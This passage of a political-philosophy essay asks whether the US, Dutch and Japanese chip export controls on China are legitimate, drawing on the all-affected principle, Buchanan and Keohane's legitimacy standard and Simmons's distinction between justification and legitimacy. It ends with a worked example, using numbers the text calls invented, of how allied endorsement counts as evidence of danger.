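Some philosophers would reject the focus on coercion. According to the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's law code and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. They illustrate it with a novel in which a Texas billionaire cools the planet on his own initiative, which helps some countries and harms others. American law could permit the project, but it is hard to believe that only Americans should decide on it.

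Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* gives the most demanding version. As Fung and Gray summarise his position, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The chip controls affect Chinese engineers and phone buyers, so on this view the three governments should have given them a vote. People in Taiwan who fear an invasion should also have had one, as should South Koreans, whose memory makers gain if Chinese competitors cannot expand. The same principle would give the Dutch a vote on China's military budget.

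China has about 1.4 billion people, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together have fewer than 500 million. If everyone in the four countries had an equal vote on the export controls, China would outnumber the other three by almost three to one, and its government would control how its citizens voted. The three allies would have handed a decision about their defence to the state they were defending themselves against. Miller gives the example of a women's recreation club that hires guards to keep out voyeurs, and asks why the voyeurs should have a vote on the club's rules. His point applies to the Chinese army if the danger is real, but not to a Chinese carmaker that loses access to the same chips without having threatened anyone.

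A narrower principle would give a vote only to people who are subject to a law. On most readings, ASML is subject to Dutch export law and a Chinese fab is not, so this principle again supports the defence based on a state's own exporters. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find that even the best account of being subject to a law has serious difficulties. They suggest treating this principle as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. If they are right, a government cannot dismiss foreign buyers just because its law does not bind them.

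A government could still owe outsiders something less than a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty for officials to review how a decision affects outsiders. The three governments met this standard to different degrees. Japan took Chinese comments before it finalized its rule, the Dutch explained their plans to Beijing, and the United States invited comments only after issuing its rule. None of this gave China much influence. Publishing a review of the effects on civilian buyers would have shown whether the governments had considered those effects, without giving anyone a veto.

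### Legitimacy and an unpublished understanding

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy that is stricter than state consent but less demanding than global democracy. They designed it for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. The January 2023 understanding has no staff, budget or claim to govern China, so it need not meet every part of the standard. But several of the requirements suit it, because the three governments coordinated a policy with effects far beyond their borders.

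One condition is the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. Buchanan and Keohane do not require every state to agree, since that would let tyrannies block valuable institutions, so Beijing's refusal would not be decisive for them. But they also deny that democratic consent is sufficient. It must be substantially voluntary, and they doubt that a weak democracy joins the WTO voluntarily if staying out would do it serious harm. Consent among democracies also does not make anyone accountable to people elsewhere. Democratic governments answer to their own voters and tend to neglect the legitimate interests of foreigners, and adding a second and third democracy does not change this.

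Buchanan and Keohane then ask whether an institution avoids serious injustice, brings benefits that no feasible alternative would bring, and acts in line with its declared goals. They define serious injustice as persistent violation of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. Withholding a lithography machine violates none of these rights, so the controls pass that test. If the danger is real, the controls plausibly bring a benefit that no feasible alternative would, because Russia's membership blocked action through the Wassenaar Arrangement and no single country could stop suppliers elsewhere from backfilling the sales it withheld.

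American policy does worse when judged against its declared goals. The United States justified its rule by citing military danger, but later agreed to sell China chips far above the rule's limit. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not make that change, so the inconsistency counts against them only if they treat the American policy as their own.

The remaining requirement is openness. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an institution is effective or follows its own rules. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look at whether it provides the information critics would need and whether it publicly defends its most controversial policies. If it persistently withholds such information, they presume it is illegitimate. They compare the outsider to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect the car.

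The understanding fails this test. When China asked at the WTO whether an agreement existed, none of the three governments confirmed or denied it. Dutch members of parliament could not publicly discuss what ministers had told them in confidence, which weakened accountability even at home. Governments have reasons for some secrecy, because public bargaining can push negotiators into rigid positions and disclosure can expose intelligence sources. Buchanan and Keohane accept that the presumption of openness can yield to such reasons. But these reasons justify secrecy during the January 2023 talks better than they justify continued silence years later, when most of the content has appeared in published rules.

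The national rules are much more open than the allies' understanding, because anyone can read the Dutch order and the Japanese ordinance, including the ministers' reasons for them. But those reasons lack detail. METI never told CISTEC which technical change had made the equipment dangerous, and Schreinemacher never explained the overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres. The governments could correct much of this without China's agreement by publishing the terms of the understanding and explaining the technical limits more fully.

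### Justified rules without authority

A rule can pass many of these tests without giving China a duty to obey it. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate, which political philosophers often confuse. Justifying a state means showing that having it is better than not having it. Showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has a right to impose duties on particular people, which for Simmons depends on its dealings with them, above all on their consent. Similarly, a gym may benefit a whole neighbourhood without having the right to charge people who never joined.

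Ekstrand applies the distinction to existing states. No state can expect every reasonable person to accept it, so none is fully legitimate. Many are still justified, because it is better for them to continue than to cease to exist.

The chip controls could be justified in this sense without having authority over China. ASML must obey the Dutch order because it operates under Dutch law. A Chinese fab that buys a controlled machine from a willing seller in another country may expose the seller to punishment, and it does wrong if it lies about who will use the machine. But it doesn't break a duty to obey the Dutch government, because it never had one. The Dutch and Japanese governments can accept this because their rules require only exporters to comply. The United States, however, needs authority over Chinese companies when it tells them what to do with American machines they already own.

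Whether the controls are justified depends on their purpose and effects. In *Economic Statecraft*, Fabre (2018) examines when states may use sanctions and conditional aid in foreign policy, judging mainly by human rights. Sanctions themselves appear to violate some rights, including property rights and the right to trade. According to a review of the book, also titled *Economic Statecraft*, Fabre shows that some of these conflicts are only apparent. For instance, the right to trade plausibly does not include a right to supply the means of serious abuse.

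Under an approach of this kind, some of the official reasons for the chip controls would support them much better than others. Keeping chips out of nuclear weapons, or out of systems that surveil Chinese citizens, protects people's basic rights. Preserving an American lead in technology does so only if the lead itself protects someone. The harm to civilian buyers would also have to be proportionate to the protection.

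Allied agreement strengthens the case for the controls because it makes them more likely to work, not because it confers authority. Japan and the Netherlands kept their own companies from supplying what American companies no longer could, and a restriction that works is easier to justify than one that only does damage. The two countries would have contributed just as much to the controls' effectiveness if they had joined under pressure.

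### Endorsement as evidence of danger

The allies' agreement might also be evidence that the danger is real. A government that gives up sales to join a control presumably has a reason, and if several governments reach the same judgment, outsiders have some grounds to trust it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the governments would have been to join if there were no danger.

Suppose an outsider thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not. In the table, an ally under little pressure joins with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. An ally under heavy pressure joins with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. All these numbers are invented.

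| | Joins if the danger is real | Joins if it is not | Ratio | Probability of real danger after one ally joins | After two join independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little pressure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% | 95% |
| Heavy pressure | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 1.2 | 54% | 59% |

The figures for one ally are calculated the same way as the earlier ones for official documents, for example 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. For two independent allies, the ratios multiply. If they join without much pressure, the odds that the danger is real are about 20 to 1 (4.5 × 4.5). Under heavy pressure the combined ratio is only 1.4, so two allies who join that way give the outsider much weaker evidence than one who joins freely.

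Shared intelligence also weakens the evidence, because the last column assumes that the allies judged separately. If The Hague and Tokyo receive the same American report, and each joins only if the report is alarming, their decisions will always match. If the report is alarming with a probability of 0.9 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it is not, the two decisions together have a ratio of 4.5, the same as one alone, and the probability that the danger is real stays at 82 percent.

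If an ally agreed because of an intelligence report the United States shared, its agreement adds nothing for an outsider who has already taken the American view into account. The United States presumably acted on the same report when it imposed its own rule, so counting the ally's agreement as well would count the report twice. Even when sharing intelligence is honest persuasion, the ally's resulting agreement has little value as independent confirmation.

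The Netherlands and Japan fall somewhere between these extremes. They had American intelligence, such as the report Rutte saw in 2019, but the Dutch services and METI's advisers had also made their own assessments. Those assessments add something to the American case, but they support the general claim that China seeks foreign technology for military purposes better than they support a control on a specific machine.

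Refusals are also evidence, and under pressure they are stronger evidence than agreement. With the same invented numbers, an ally under heavy pressure stays out with a probability of 0.05 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, so a refusal would lower the probability of real danger from 50 to 20 percent. By this reasoning, the allies' decision not to ban servicing in 2024, despite a reported threat, suggests that they thought maintenance less dangerous than Washington did. They may also have found a ban too expensive or unfair to existing customers, so their decision is weaker evidence than the example implies.

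This evidence is of little use to Beijing, which knows more about its army's plans than The Hague or Tokyo does. It is more useful to an undecided government, such as South Korea's, or to a Dutch voter who cannot read the classified reports. They would learn more from a published assessment based on Dutch or Japanese sources than from another ally joining after reading the American reports.
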